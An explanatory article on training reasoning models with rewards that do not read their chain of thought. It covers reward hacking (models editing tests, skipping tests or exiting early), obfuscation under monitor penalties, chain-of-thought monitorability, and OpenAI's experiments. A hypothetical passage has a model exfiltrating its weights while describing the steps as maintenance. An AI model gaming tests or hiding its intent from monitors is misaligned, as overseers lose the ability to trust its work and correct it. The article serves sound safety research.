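# Training AI models without grading their reasoning

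## What it means for a reward not to read a model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before it answers a question or takes an action. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A grader can be a few lines of code that compare a number with the correct answer, or another language model that reads a transcript and scores it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses the second kind.

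A grader can receive the whole transcript or only the output, meaning the answer, the code and the calls to outside tools. Reasoning is ungraded when no grader receives the chain of thought at any point in training. The model then has no direct incentive to write reasoning that looks good, and developers who train this way hope the reasoning will stay informative to anyone who checks it for signs of misbehaviour.

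### One gradient, two rewards

Call the prompt $x$, the chain of thought $z$ and the output $y$. The model writes $z$ first, with probability $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, and then $y$, with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$. Here $\pi$ is the model regarded as a rule that assigns probabilities to texts, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the grader receives only the prompt and the output, so that the reward is $R(x,y)$. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

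$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big)\Big].$$

$J$ is the average reward that the model earns, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many sampled chains of thought and outputs. $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of parameter change that increases the quantity after it fastest, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ is the direction that makes the chain of thought $z$ more likely. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient in this form for questions with a known answer, where $R$ is 1 if the model's answer matches and 0 otherwise.

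The reward contains no $z$, but it still trains the reasoning, because it multiplies both terms in the bracket and one of them, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, involves only the reasoning. When an answer is right, the update makes both the answer and the reasoning that preceded it more likely.

Common training methods reward or penalize each attempt as a whole. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes one version, in which the model makes several attempts at the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the spread of the group's rewards, and applies the result to every token (word or piece of a word) in the attempt. If two of four attempts succeed, every token in the failures gets −1 and every token in the successes gets +1, including the tokens in any false start.

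Averaging over the possible outputs shows what an output-only reward selects for. The part of the gradient that acts on the reasoning becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\bar R(x,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big], \qquad \bar R(x,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

With right-or-wrong rewards, $\bar R(x,z)$ is the probability that the model answers correctly after writing $z$. Two chains of thought that lead to the right answer equally often are therefore reinforced equally on average, whatever they contain. Zhou and colleagues use this fact to train without sampling an answer. They reward each chain of thought with the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after it. If only one answer is correct, the expected gradient is the same as with sampled answers, and the estimate is less noisy. Their method is an edge case for the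 definition of ungraded reasoning, because $z$ is formally an input to the reward, but the reward is not based on a judgment of its wording.

Now let the grader have the chain of thought too:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y,z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big)\Big].$$

When a reward reads the reasoning, two attempts with identical outputs can earn different rewards if their reasoning differs. Training then favours the wording that scores better, which puts direct pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, liken reasoning without such pressure to a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a result. Training shapes activations only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. The researchers argue that a chain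 of thought shaped the same way may therefore contain things that training penalises in outputs, such as an intent to misbehave.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that output rewards alone can substantially change how a model reasons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on that model and its successor, describes two equally weighted rewards. One was for a correct answer, and the other was for putting the reasoning between designated tags, regardless of its content. During training, accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek set no reward for length, reflection or vocabulary, but the responses grew much longer, the model increasingly re-examined its own steps, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in those passages.

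Less obviously, an update made to improve $y$ can also change how the model writes $z$, because the same parameters produce both. A model rewarded for harmless-looking answers might come to write harmless-looking reasoning, even if no grader ever saw that reasoning. This effect can be called spillover. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* warned in early 2025 that it could happen, and Korbak and colleagues trace it to the shared parameters.

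DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was trained with some rewards that depended on its reasoning and some that did not. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, to minimize interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward scored the whole response, including the reasoning. Another reward measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this language reward slightly reduced performance, but the company kept it for readability. A claim that a developer "does not grade reasoning" therefore needs to be checked for each reward.

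It also doesn't cover training outside reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to reason about its safety rules. Researchers put the relevant rules into the prompt, had a model generate reasoning and an answer, filtered the results with a reward model, and deleted the rules from the prompt. They then trained a model to imitate the remaining reasoning and answers. This supervised fine-tuning directly shapes the content of the reasoning without needing to reward it.

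### A test edited instead of a bug fixed

In a made-up example, a function should add up the prices in a basket, but a bug makes it skip the last item. A test checks that prices of 2, 3 and 5 add up to 10, but the function returns 5. A model prompted to make the tests pass changes the expected value in the test file from 10 to 5. The grader runs the tests, they pass, and the reward is 1, even though the bug is still there.

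This is reward hacking, which OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) defines as earning high reward through behaviour that does not match the designers' intentions. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally returned the values a test expected without solving the problem, or modified the tests, mostly after failing several times to find a general solution. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

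Suppose the model could have written either of two chains of thought before the edit. The first is "I can't find the bug. If I change the expected value to 5, the test will pass." The second is "The expected value looks out of date. I'll update it to 5." Suppose also that in both cases the model made the edit because the test was failing, and that nothing in the code suggested 10 was out of date.

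The candid version is faithful because it reports the factor that produced the output. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues ask whether a model's stated reasoning explains its actual process for reaching an answer. Anthropic compares the model to a student who receives a note with the answer before an exam. A faithful student mentions the note when explaining the choice. Researchers can run the same test on a model by adding a hint to the prompt, checking whether the answer changes, and then looking for a mention of the hint in the reasoning.

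Monitorability is a different property. It concerns how well a monitor, meaning a model or person that reads the chain of thought to spot misbehaviour, can tell from the text whether the model has cheated. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a formal version. With the letters changed to match those above, let $a$ be the attribute of interest (here, cheating) and let $g(a \mid x,y)$ be the verdict that a checker would reach from the prompt and the output. The ideal monitor of the reasoning is

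$$m(a \mid x,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[g(a \mid x,y)\big].$$

The ideal monitor works out which outputs are likely to follow this chain of thought and averages the checker's verdicts on them. This can help only if the reasoning carries some information about the output beyond what the prompt gives. The paper measures this extra information as conditional mutual information. Real monitors have to approximate both $\pi$ and $g$, so they fall short of the ideal.

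The "out of date" version shows why the gap matters. It describes the planned edit, so an ideal monitor would foresee and condemn it, but a hurried monitor that accepts the explanation without questioning it would let the edit through. Monitorability thus depends on who is reading and what they are looking for. It also does not require complete faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit many of the factors behind an output and still reveal the cheating.

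An output-only reward gives 1 to both the candid and the disguised cheat, so it reinforces cheating in either form, which is a real drawback of the practice. If training also subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ whenever a monitor flags the reasoning, the candid cheat receives $1-\lambda$, while the disguised cheat and an honest repair of the function both receive 1. Training then makes the candid cheat less likely, but what replaces it depends on which alternative the model finds more often, and for a hard bug that may well be the disguised cheat. If the model keeps making the cheating edits but its reasoning stops revealing them, the result is obfuscation, which OpenAI observed in an experiment it published in March 2025. Obfuscation in this sense doesn't require the model to plan it, only that the penalised wording becomes rarer while the behaviour does not.

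### Grader, monitors, staff and users

People who call a model's reasoning "hidden" may mean that the developer withholds it from the grader, from monitors, from its own staff or from users. Leaving reasoning ungraded means withholding it from the grader, and developers normally still use monitors that read it.

OpenAI, for instance, prompted GPT-4o to monitor a newer reasoning model during training, using that model's chain of thought, actions and final outputs. The monitor caught far more reward hacking with the chain of thought than with actions alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists it as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing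 and code review. A flag from such a monitor need not affect the reward. Korbak and colleagues mention blocking the response, replacing it with a safer action or sending it for closer review.

Staff read reasoning too, sometimes to find out whether a model failed an evaluation because the test software was broken. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had an earlier Claude model classify the thinking in 9,833 conversations, then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. The earlier model marked 0.37% as deceptive, and many of those were role-play that called for some dishonesty.

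Developers decide separately what reasoning to show users. OpenAI showed users of o1, its first reasoning model, only a summary written by a model. Anthropic showed the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in raw form, except where a classifier that checked the text as the model produced it found potentially harmful material. Users saw a notice in place of that material. The classifier changed only the display, so the model still wrote those passages and could still use them. OpenAI has similarly suggested having a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning for users, so that developers don't have to train the original model to produce presentable reasoning.

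In practice these arrangements affect one another. Korbak and colleagues point out that if human raters see the chain of thought while judging answers, it may affect their preferences, and a reward model trained on those preferences will pass on any influence even though it never receives the reasoning. Monitoring can also influence training indirectly. When staff fix the flaws in a training task that a monitor has exposed, the flaws it missed remain, and over many training runs this might favour reasoning that monitors cannot catch. OpenAI's researchers raised that concern about their own work in March 2025 but said they had not yet found evidence of the effect.

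### Where the practice came from

The worry is older than reasoning models. In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He meant that if training punishes whatever a detector of bad thoughts finds, it partly selects for bad thoughts that the detector misses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *The Most Forbidden Technique* and summarizes it as a rule that models should be trained only on their final output, never on their method or on what an inspection of the method finds.

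For chains of thought in particular, the evidence that this idea is early comes from the recollection of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that people had speculated in internal discussions since 2023, and probably before, that training bad thoughts out of the chain of thought would produce obfuscated bad thoughts.

OpenAI made the idea public in September 2024, when it announced o1. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI wrote that a hidden chain of thought could let it monitor the model, for example for signs that it was manipulating the user, if the text was faithful and legible. This required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI concluded that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It hid the text from users partly because it did not want to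 show them an unaligned chain of thought. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

That sentence seems to conflict with OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, published three months later, which trained o-series models on chains of thought that cite company policy. The September post itself praised integrating policies into the reasoning. The two are compatible if "train onto" means rewarding reasoning for how it looks, rather than supplying examples of how to reason about a rule, but OpenAI did not make that distinction in the post.

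In January 2025, DeepSeek used output-only rewards for R1-Zero for reasons largely unrelated to oversight. Its researchers suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover, and they had seen models exploit learned reward models during large-scale training.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it explained that it had not applied its standard character training, which gives Claude its personality, to the model's thinking. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) says the aim was to give the model "maximum leeway" in reaching an answer, though its thoughts could then be wrong, half-baked or colder in tone than users expected. Anthropic listed detecting deception among the benefits of visible thinking, but cautioned that models often base decisions on factors they leave out of their reasoning. It also speculated that models might start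 to hide some of their thoughts if they learn that those thoughts are displayed.

In these statements, neither company promises to keep the reasoning from every grader. Anthropic rules out character training on the reasoning, and OpenAI rules out training it for policy compliance or user preferences. Either company could still reward reasoning for being brief or staying in one language without contradicting its statement. In March 2025, OpenAI recommended that developers put no strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, also quoted by Mowshowitz, welcomed the recommendation and said Anthropic had described the same policy as its own. The February post, at least, does not state a policy that broad.

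## Arguments for and against leaving reasoning ungraded

The usual case for keeping reasoning away from the grader has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On hard tasks, a model can succeed only if it writes out its reasoning.
2. If the reward depends only on results, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan.
3. A model that pursues a bad plan on a hard task will therefore probably describe it in text that a monitor can read.

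Korbak and colleagues defend both premises, with reservations about each. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a matching industry norm that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". Either premise can be false even if the other is true, and different critics tend to dispute different premises.

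### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

Almost all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only up the stack. To calculate further with a result from an upper layer, the model has to write a token and read it back in at the bottom. Suppose the model has 100 layers and each performs one step. A plan with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, then needs at least ten trips up the stack, so the model has to pass intermediate results through the text at least nine times. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as working memory for problems of this kind.

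The model has to write something, but people may not be able to understand it, because it could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human text gives them a strong tendency to use language as people do.

On easier tasks, a model may still write out its plan from habit. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, and they trust it less than a need to reason in writing. For example, changing a 10 to a 5 in the basket test takes no long calculation, so a model that announces the edit did not have to. Much of the evidence that models reveal their misbehaviour may also reflect habit. Some write "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw, and Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of this reasoning the models needed to write out.

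### Why a reward for results leaves the plan in view

OpenAI stated the second premise in December 2025, writing that reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to treat its chain of thought as "a private space" where no idea is penalized, just as nobody punishes people for "thought crimes". A chat model asked to think step by step has no such space, because its reasoning is part of its answer and has to obey the same rules. OpenAI added that training in effect searches for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a rewarded answer, which should keep relevant thinking in the text.

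When the reward ignores the reasoning, a model loses no reward by announcing a cheat there. The argument therefore doesn't require the model to know it is safe from punishment, although the metaphor suggests such knowledge.

Training that leaves reasoning ungraded also doesn't penalize a model for failing to state what it plans to do. *Vestigial Reasoning in RL* illustrates the problem with a model that approves or denies loans. At first, the model doesn't know the best strategy, which might be to approve Canadians and reject Americans. Its reasoning varies at random early in training. Some chains of thought happen to precede the right decision, and training reinforces every phrase in them, including phrases unrelated to the decision. The reasoning can end up full of useless patterns that once happened to accompany reward. A monitor could infer little from them about why the model rejected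 an applicant.

OpenAI lists other ways that rewarding results could make reasoning less informative. A limit on length gives the model an incentive to reason less. The model may also reach rewarded answers more easily if it avoids lines of thought that tend to end badly, and random drift over a long training run could make its reasoning less informative too. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes another way, spillover. These effects are all consistent with the premise, which is only that the model has no direct incentive to hide its thinking. But the absence of that incentive isn't enough to make the reasoning informative. The model must also need to write out its thinking, do so out of habit, or have an added incentive. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes one such incentive, a reward for reasoning that carries information about the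 output.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that developers would probably do better not to optimise against chains of thought, but worries that people see this as a panacea. Hubinger's concern is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model can leave its deception out of its chain of thought. The incentive argument covers only what training rewards, so it does not rule out a model hiding a plan for some other reason. Any protection against that would have to come from the difficulty of carrying out the plan without writing it down.

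### A test that training has not touched

Another argument for leaving reasoning ungraded is that it can then serve as a held-out test, like exam questions that a teacher keeps out of the lessons. Suppose a developer penalises cheating in a model's code until the grader finds no more of it. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have found cheats that the grader misses. If the model's reasoning was never graded, reading it can help the developer tell which happened. If training also penalised thoughts about cheating, the reasoning would probably look clean in either case, so clean reasoning would be only weak evidence that the model had stopped cheating.

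*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) illustrates the difference with a numerical example. Suppose 90% of a developer's training methods produce a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks methods at random and discards every model that fails. Out of 100 models, about 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

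Suppose the developer now penalizes the model during training for failing the test. If a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, training will probably find that change, and the chance of alignment stays near the original 10%. MacDermott compares this to announcing in advance the French phrase that people must translate to win a prize for French speakers. The 50% follows from arithmetic, but MacDermott acknowledges that the figure of about 10% after this training rests on an intuition about how training behaves.

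Only 18 in 100 models pass, so a developer using this strategy should expect to train five or six to get one that does. The gain is also much smaller with worse odds. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, passing raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. In the original example, passing two independent tests, each as good as the first, would raise the chance to 90% instead of 50%. Commenters on the post objected that training methods may succeed or fail together, because alignment is either easy or hard, in which case trying another method from the list would help little.

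*When Is It Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?*, a response to MacDermott, disputes the sharp line between the two uses. Almost everything developers already train on has some correlation with alignment, so no training run starts from a baseline free of such signals. In practice, developers choose which signals to train on and which to hold in reserve.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reproduces a debate on a similar point between Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and the researcher Bronson Schoen. Nanda defended research on training with model internals, the activations inside the network. He wrote that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, so allowing this for outputs and forbidding it for internals may be "an isolated demand for rigor". Schoen answered that the point is to have a held-out detector, one that isn't used in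 training. Schoen argued that developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and the internals, but after training on the internals they have no deeper level left to check. Nanda replied that internals contain many signals, and that if training breaks one detector, another may still work.

Schoen's argument, as applied to chains of thought, depends on how good the remaining tests are. Nanda acknowledged that chains of thought are easy to read and clearly useful, whereas researchers had yet to show that model internals can be used for anything important beyond detecting misuse. As long as that is true, a developer who trains on the reasoning loses a good check and has to rely on worse ones.

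A monitorability test can also fail without anyone noticing. Redwood Research describes a scenario in which a grader sees the reasoning in a tiny share of attempts and gives a lower reward when the model mentions misaligned goals. The model learns to leave out only those mentions, so its overall monitorability score stays the same.

### One hundred rewarded attempts

A penalty on reasoning can reduce cheating and conceal it at the same time. Suppose 100 attempts all earned full reward. In 80 the model solved the task honestly, in 12 it cheated and said so in its reasoning, and in 8 it cheated silently. A monitor then reads the reasoning and halves the reward of every stated cheat. As a crude model of training, suppose the next set of attempts is drawn in proportion to reward. The weights are 80, 6 and 8, for a total of 94, so silent cheats now make up 8/94 of attempts. A second round halves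 the weight of the stated cheats again.

| | Honest | Stated cheats | Silent cheats | All cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| Penalty on stated cheats, round 1 | 85.1% | 6.4% | 8.5% | 14.9% |
| Penalty on stated cheats, round 2 | 87.9% | 3.3% | 8.8% | 12.1% |
| Penalty on all cheats, round 1 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Penalty on all cheats, round 2 | 94.1% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 5.9% |

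The penalty on stated cheats reduces cheating from 20% to 14.9% after one round and 12.1% after two. Silent cheating rises from 8% to 8.5% and then 8.8%, because silent cheats keep their full weight while the total shrinks. A developer who relied on the monitor's flags would think cheating had fallen by nearly three quarters, from 12% to 3.3%, when the true rate had fallen by about two fifths. With further rounds, stated cheating disappears and the overall rate levels off at 8/88, or 9.1%, all of it silent.

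An alternative is a better output grader that recognises every cheat from the code and halves its reward, whatever the reasoning contains. With this grader, cheating falls to 11.1% and then 5.9%, and the model still discloses three in five of its cheats, as it did at the start. Where developers can build such a grader, it is clearly the better choice. Real graders miss some kinds of cheat, which training then favours.

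The toy model has three fixed types of attempt, so a stated cheat can never turn into a silent one. In a real model, changing a few words might be enough. If every stated cheat turned silent, 20% of attempts would again be cheats, and the monitor would find none of them. This corresponds to MacDermott's 10% case, in which training gets around the test. If no stated cheats turned silent, resampling would resemble the 50% case, in which the developer only discards failures.

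The toy model also leaves out generalisation, which could help. All attempts come from the same parameters, so a penalty on stated cheats may also discourage silent ones. If the first round made silent cheats 7% less likely relative to honest attempts, their share would fall slightly below 8% instead of rising. The toy model can't show which effect is larger. It also leaves out failed attempts and false alarms, and treats all cheats as equally harmful.

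The information available to the monitor also matters, as Josh Levy pointed out about OpenAI's obfuscation experiment, described in Baker, Huizinga and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). The monitor read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could escape the penalty just by hiding its intent. Levy argued that if the monitor had also seen the code edits, solving the task honestly might have been easier than disguising both the reasoning and the edits.

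### What developers give up

Reasoning is a readily available source of supervision, and OpenAI once recommended using it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that rewarding each correct step in a math problem worked better than rewarding only the final answer. The company also saw a benefit for alignment, because the method directly trained the model to write reasoning that people endorse.

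Korbak and colleagues, who want to preserve monitorability, concede that process supervision might make models reason more safely and help with tasks that are hard to evaluate. In a literature review, for example, a grader may not be able to tell from a polished summary that the model guessed at a study's findings, but the reasoning may show this explicitly. If process supervision greatly improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly, Korbak and colleagues think developers might reasonably accept the trade. They warn that a firm commitment to keep chains of thought as they are could rule it out.

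Rewarding results reinforces bad reasoning whenever it earns the reward. Suppose a model tries honestly in 80% of attempts and succeeds in half of those, while the other 20% are cheats that always earn the reward. Resampling attempts in proportion to reward raises the share of cheats to 33% after one round and 50% after two. Even if the model's reasoning openly described every cheat, so that a monitor could report them all accurately, training would still make cheating more common.

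*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a comment by Kokotajlo on OpenAI's experiment. Kokotajlo grants that rewarding only outcomes produces plenty of reward hacking, but considers this tolerable because the hacking shows in the chain of thought, at least until models get much smarter. Kokotajlo thinks rewarding only the process is probably fairly safe too, but doubts that it can produce the most capable models, and sees mixing the two as the mistake. This view is close to a later framework that sorts rewards on reasoning by whether they are aligned with, orthogonal to or in conflict with the reward on outputs.

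A commenter on Kokotajlo's *OpenAI: Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* suggested a compromise in which the model would think in a private chain of thought before presenting each finished step to a process grader. The private text would stay ungraded, so a monitor could check it for attempts to game the grader.

Bad habits of thought might also do harm when the output they lead to is fine. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* trained a model on correctly labelled outputs and still got a reward hacker. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified one of the tests as incorrect. Perhaps training on such traces strengthened a preoccupation with tests, which then affected what the model did. If so, a grader that approves only honest outputs can still reinforce the habit, and developers have to look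 at the reasoning to notice. The traces don't prove this, because half of them never mention a test, and a model can also pick up traits from training data that shows no visible sign of them.

Developers who want to correct reasoning have gentler options than a penalty. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes having the model describe the flagged misbehaviour, extracting a general principle from the description, and training the model to reason about that principle. The essay's best guess is that this would cause less obfuscation than penalising every bad thought. Schoen objects that companies act on such guesses, using a helpful method until someone proves that it causes obfuscation. Schoen thinks companies should have to show beforehand that it does not.

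### Developers who read the reasoning and adjust training

Developers can still optimise the reasoning themselves even if the grader never sees it. Mowshowitz quotes a short fable by the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks gradients so that no optimisation pressure can reach it. Toad points out that there is still selection pressure. Suppose staff read the reasoning from a training run, dislike it, change the data or the reward, and retrain until the reasoning looks better. They have then selected the final model partly for how its reasoning looks, even though no grader has read it.

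Whether this does harm depends on what differs between the runs. Say the monitor flags 12% of attempts in one run and 6% in the next. The second model may cheat half as often, or it may cheat just as often but reveal it in its reasoning half as often. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so a developer who always keeps the run with fewer flags will sometimes keep the model whose reasoning is less revealing.

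Selecting among runs puts much weaker pressure on reasoning than penalizing it does. Picking one run out of 16 conveys at most four bits of information about which reasoning the developer prefers, while a penalty can act on every attempt in a run. But MacDermott notes that developers don't just sample runs at random, because they use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Developers also tune image classifiers this way, and overfitting to the validation data is a far smaller problem there than overfitting to the training data. That offers some reassurance, but it may not hold for a company that makes hundreds of small adjustments over several generations of models.

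The effect also depends on what the staff change. If they repair a broken test that let the model cheat, the model can no longer exploit that flaw, whether or not it states the cheat in its reasoning. If they delete the flagged attempts and train on the rest, the effect is the same as that of the toy model's penalty with the reward for stated cheats cut to zero. Mowshowitz counts any use of the monitor's findings that affects any model as optimisation pressure. Taken literally, this includes repairing the test, but he advises using that pressure wisely, which allows such repairs.

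Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* is more favourable to iteration. It lists iterating against a misalignment detector, or even training against it, among the ways to study how to remove misalignment, and says this is more useful the more robust the detector is. A developer who iterates on reasoning could check robustness with a test that wasn't used to choose the run, such as a set of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat and a reliable record of when the model cheated.

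### When a model cannot avoid writing the plan down

Some researchers think the first premise matters more than the second. Suppose training has penalised every harmful-looking thought, and a model is trying to copy its own weights out of a company's network unnoticed. This takes hundreds of steps, each depending on earlier ones. The model can avoid the word "steal", but its reasoning still has to track which servers it has tried and what it plans to do next.

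Korbak and colleagues make this argument cautiously. They say monitoring may remain useful on tasks hard enough to require a chain of thought, even if a model has partly lost the habit of thinking aloud. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further, arguing that some methods of training on reasoning could probably improve alignment while leaving models unable to plan a sophisticated catastrophe without it showing. It predicts that simply penalizing bad thoughts would work less well.

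Even when a model must write out its reasoning to complete a task, the information is only guaranteed to be somewhere in the text. A model could describe each step of the theft as routine maintenance, and a monitor might accept that. Training pressure on the reasoning makes this more likely because it favours wording the monitor accepts. The risk depends largely on controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought may contain. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled with this and called the limitation reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

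Some dangerous acts need little reasoning. For example, a model with the right permissions can delete a company's backups with one command. Korbak and colleagues expect such cases to become more common as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks, and they leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

The set of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. OpenAI's November study found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their pretrained base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link and points to architectural changes as another cause. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token.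 If the 100-layer model looped four times, it could take 400 steps per token, and the 1,000-step plan would have to pass through the text twice instead of nine times.

OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as it scales them up. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-deployment tests. As models need to write out less of their reasoning, monitors depend more on models writing it out by habit, and penalizing reasoning can train that habit away. This strengthens the case for leaving reasoning ungraded, though leaving it ungraded cannot make a model write down steps it no longer needs to write.

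## Experiments in which the reward penalises what the reasoning says

In March 2025 OpenAI published the first experiment in which a penalty on thoughts about cheating led a model to cheat without revealing it. The researchers, Baker and colleagues, first used a monitor only to observe a model in training, then trained another model with the monitor's verdict in its reward. Other researchers have since tried similar penalties on small open models, and a 2026 framework is meant to predict which rewards on reasoning do damage.

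### Catching cheats during training

The observed model belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini and was OpenAI's most advanced at the time. In each task, it received a code repository and had to add functionality that would make all the unit tests pass. The model found two cheats that worked in nearly every task: making the program exit before all the tests had run, and raising an exception that made the testing software skip them. Training quickly reinforced both cheats until staff fixed the flaws that allowed them.

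Both cheats leave a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a text search and count how many the monitor had caught. The monitor was GPT-4o with a simple prompt. One version saw only the model's actions and final outputs, and another also saw the chain of thought. The researchers also tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

| Share of cheats caught | Early exit | Skipped tests | Both together |
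|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the reasoning | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o with the reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% |

GPT-4o caught more cheating when it could read the reasoning, with few additional false alarms. About 77% of the attempts it flagged contained one of the two cheats, compared with 81% when it couldn't read the reasoning, and some of the rest were probably cheats of other kinds. GPT-4o-mini often failed to give a verdict, so its low scores may partly reflect trouble with long prompts.

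In two of the misses that Baker and colleagues print, GPT-4o identified the behaviour but excused it. It did so in one case because the model had also written some working code, and in the other because it judged that the model had skipped tests only for optional features.

Other cheats were specific to one task. The model once decompiled a reference solution that staff had left in the files by mistake. Another time it replaced part of a data-analysis library with a dummy version, then deleted or gutted 19 other files until the tests passed. GPT-4o flagged these too, but its catch rate for such cheats is unknown because no text search can find them all. The researchers reported only that they had come across few coding cheats it had missed.

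### Putting the verdict into the reward

For the training experiment, the researchers used a less advanced model and made its cheating easy to measure. They gave it the ability to edit the tests and the testing software, but told it in the prompt not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed all the tests as edited but failed at least one when the researchers undid the edits. This measure misses other cheats, such as writing the expected answers into the code, but editing the tests was the cheat the model learned most easily.

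GPT-4o now read only the chain of thought. In the baseline run, where the reward depended only on the tests, cheating rose steadily, and by halfway through training GPT-4o was catching almost all of it. GPT-4o's recall, the share of cheats it caught, improved although it wasn't retrained, because the model being trained stated its plans more and more openly. The case for ungraded reasoning predicts this, at least for a cheat this easy to describe.

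In the other run, the model had to pass the tests and avoid being flagged by GPT-4o. It solved more tasks honestly than the baseline model throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and GPT-4o's recall fell to near zero. OpenAI concluded that the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour. In a typical case, the model discussed plausible causes of a bug and then altered a test so that it would always pass.

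A developer could also use the monitor as a filter, without training on its verdicts. To compare the two uses, Baker and colleagues had each model attempt a task up to 32 times, until GPT-4o, the monitor, accepted an attempt. Early in training, the penalised model did better than even the filtered baseline, producing more honest solutions and cheating no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheats became much more common among the penalised model's accepted attempts but stayed rare among the baseline's. By midway, the baseline model often produced nothing acceptable in 32 tries, though a developer who gets no answer at least knows that something is wrong.

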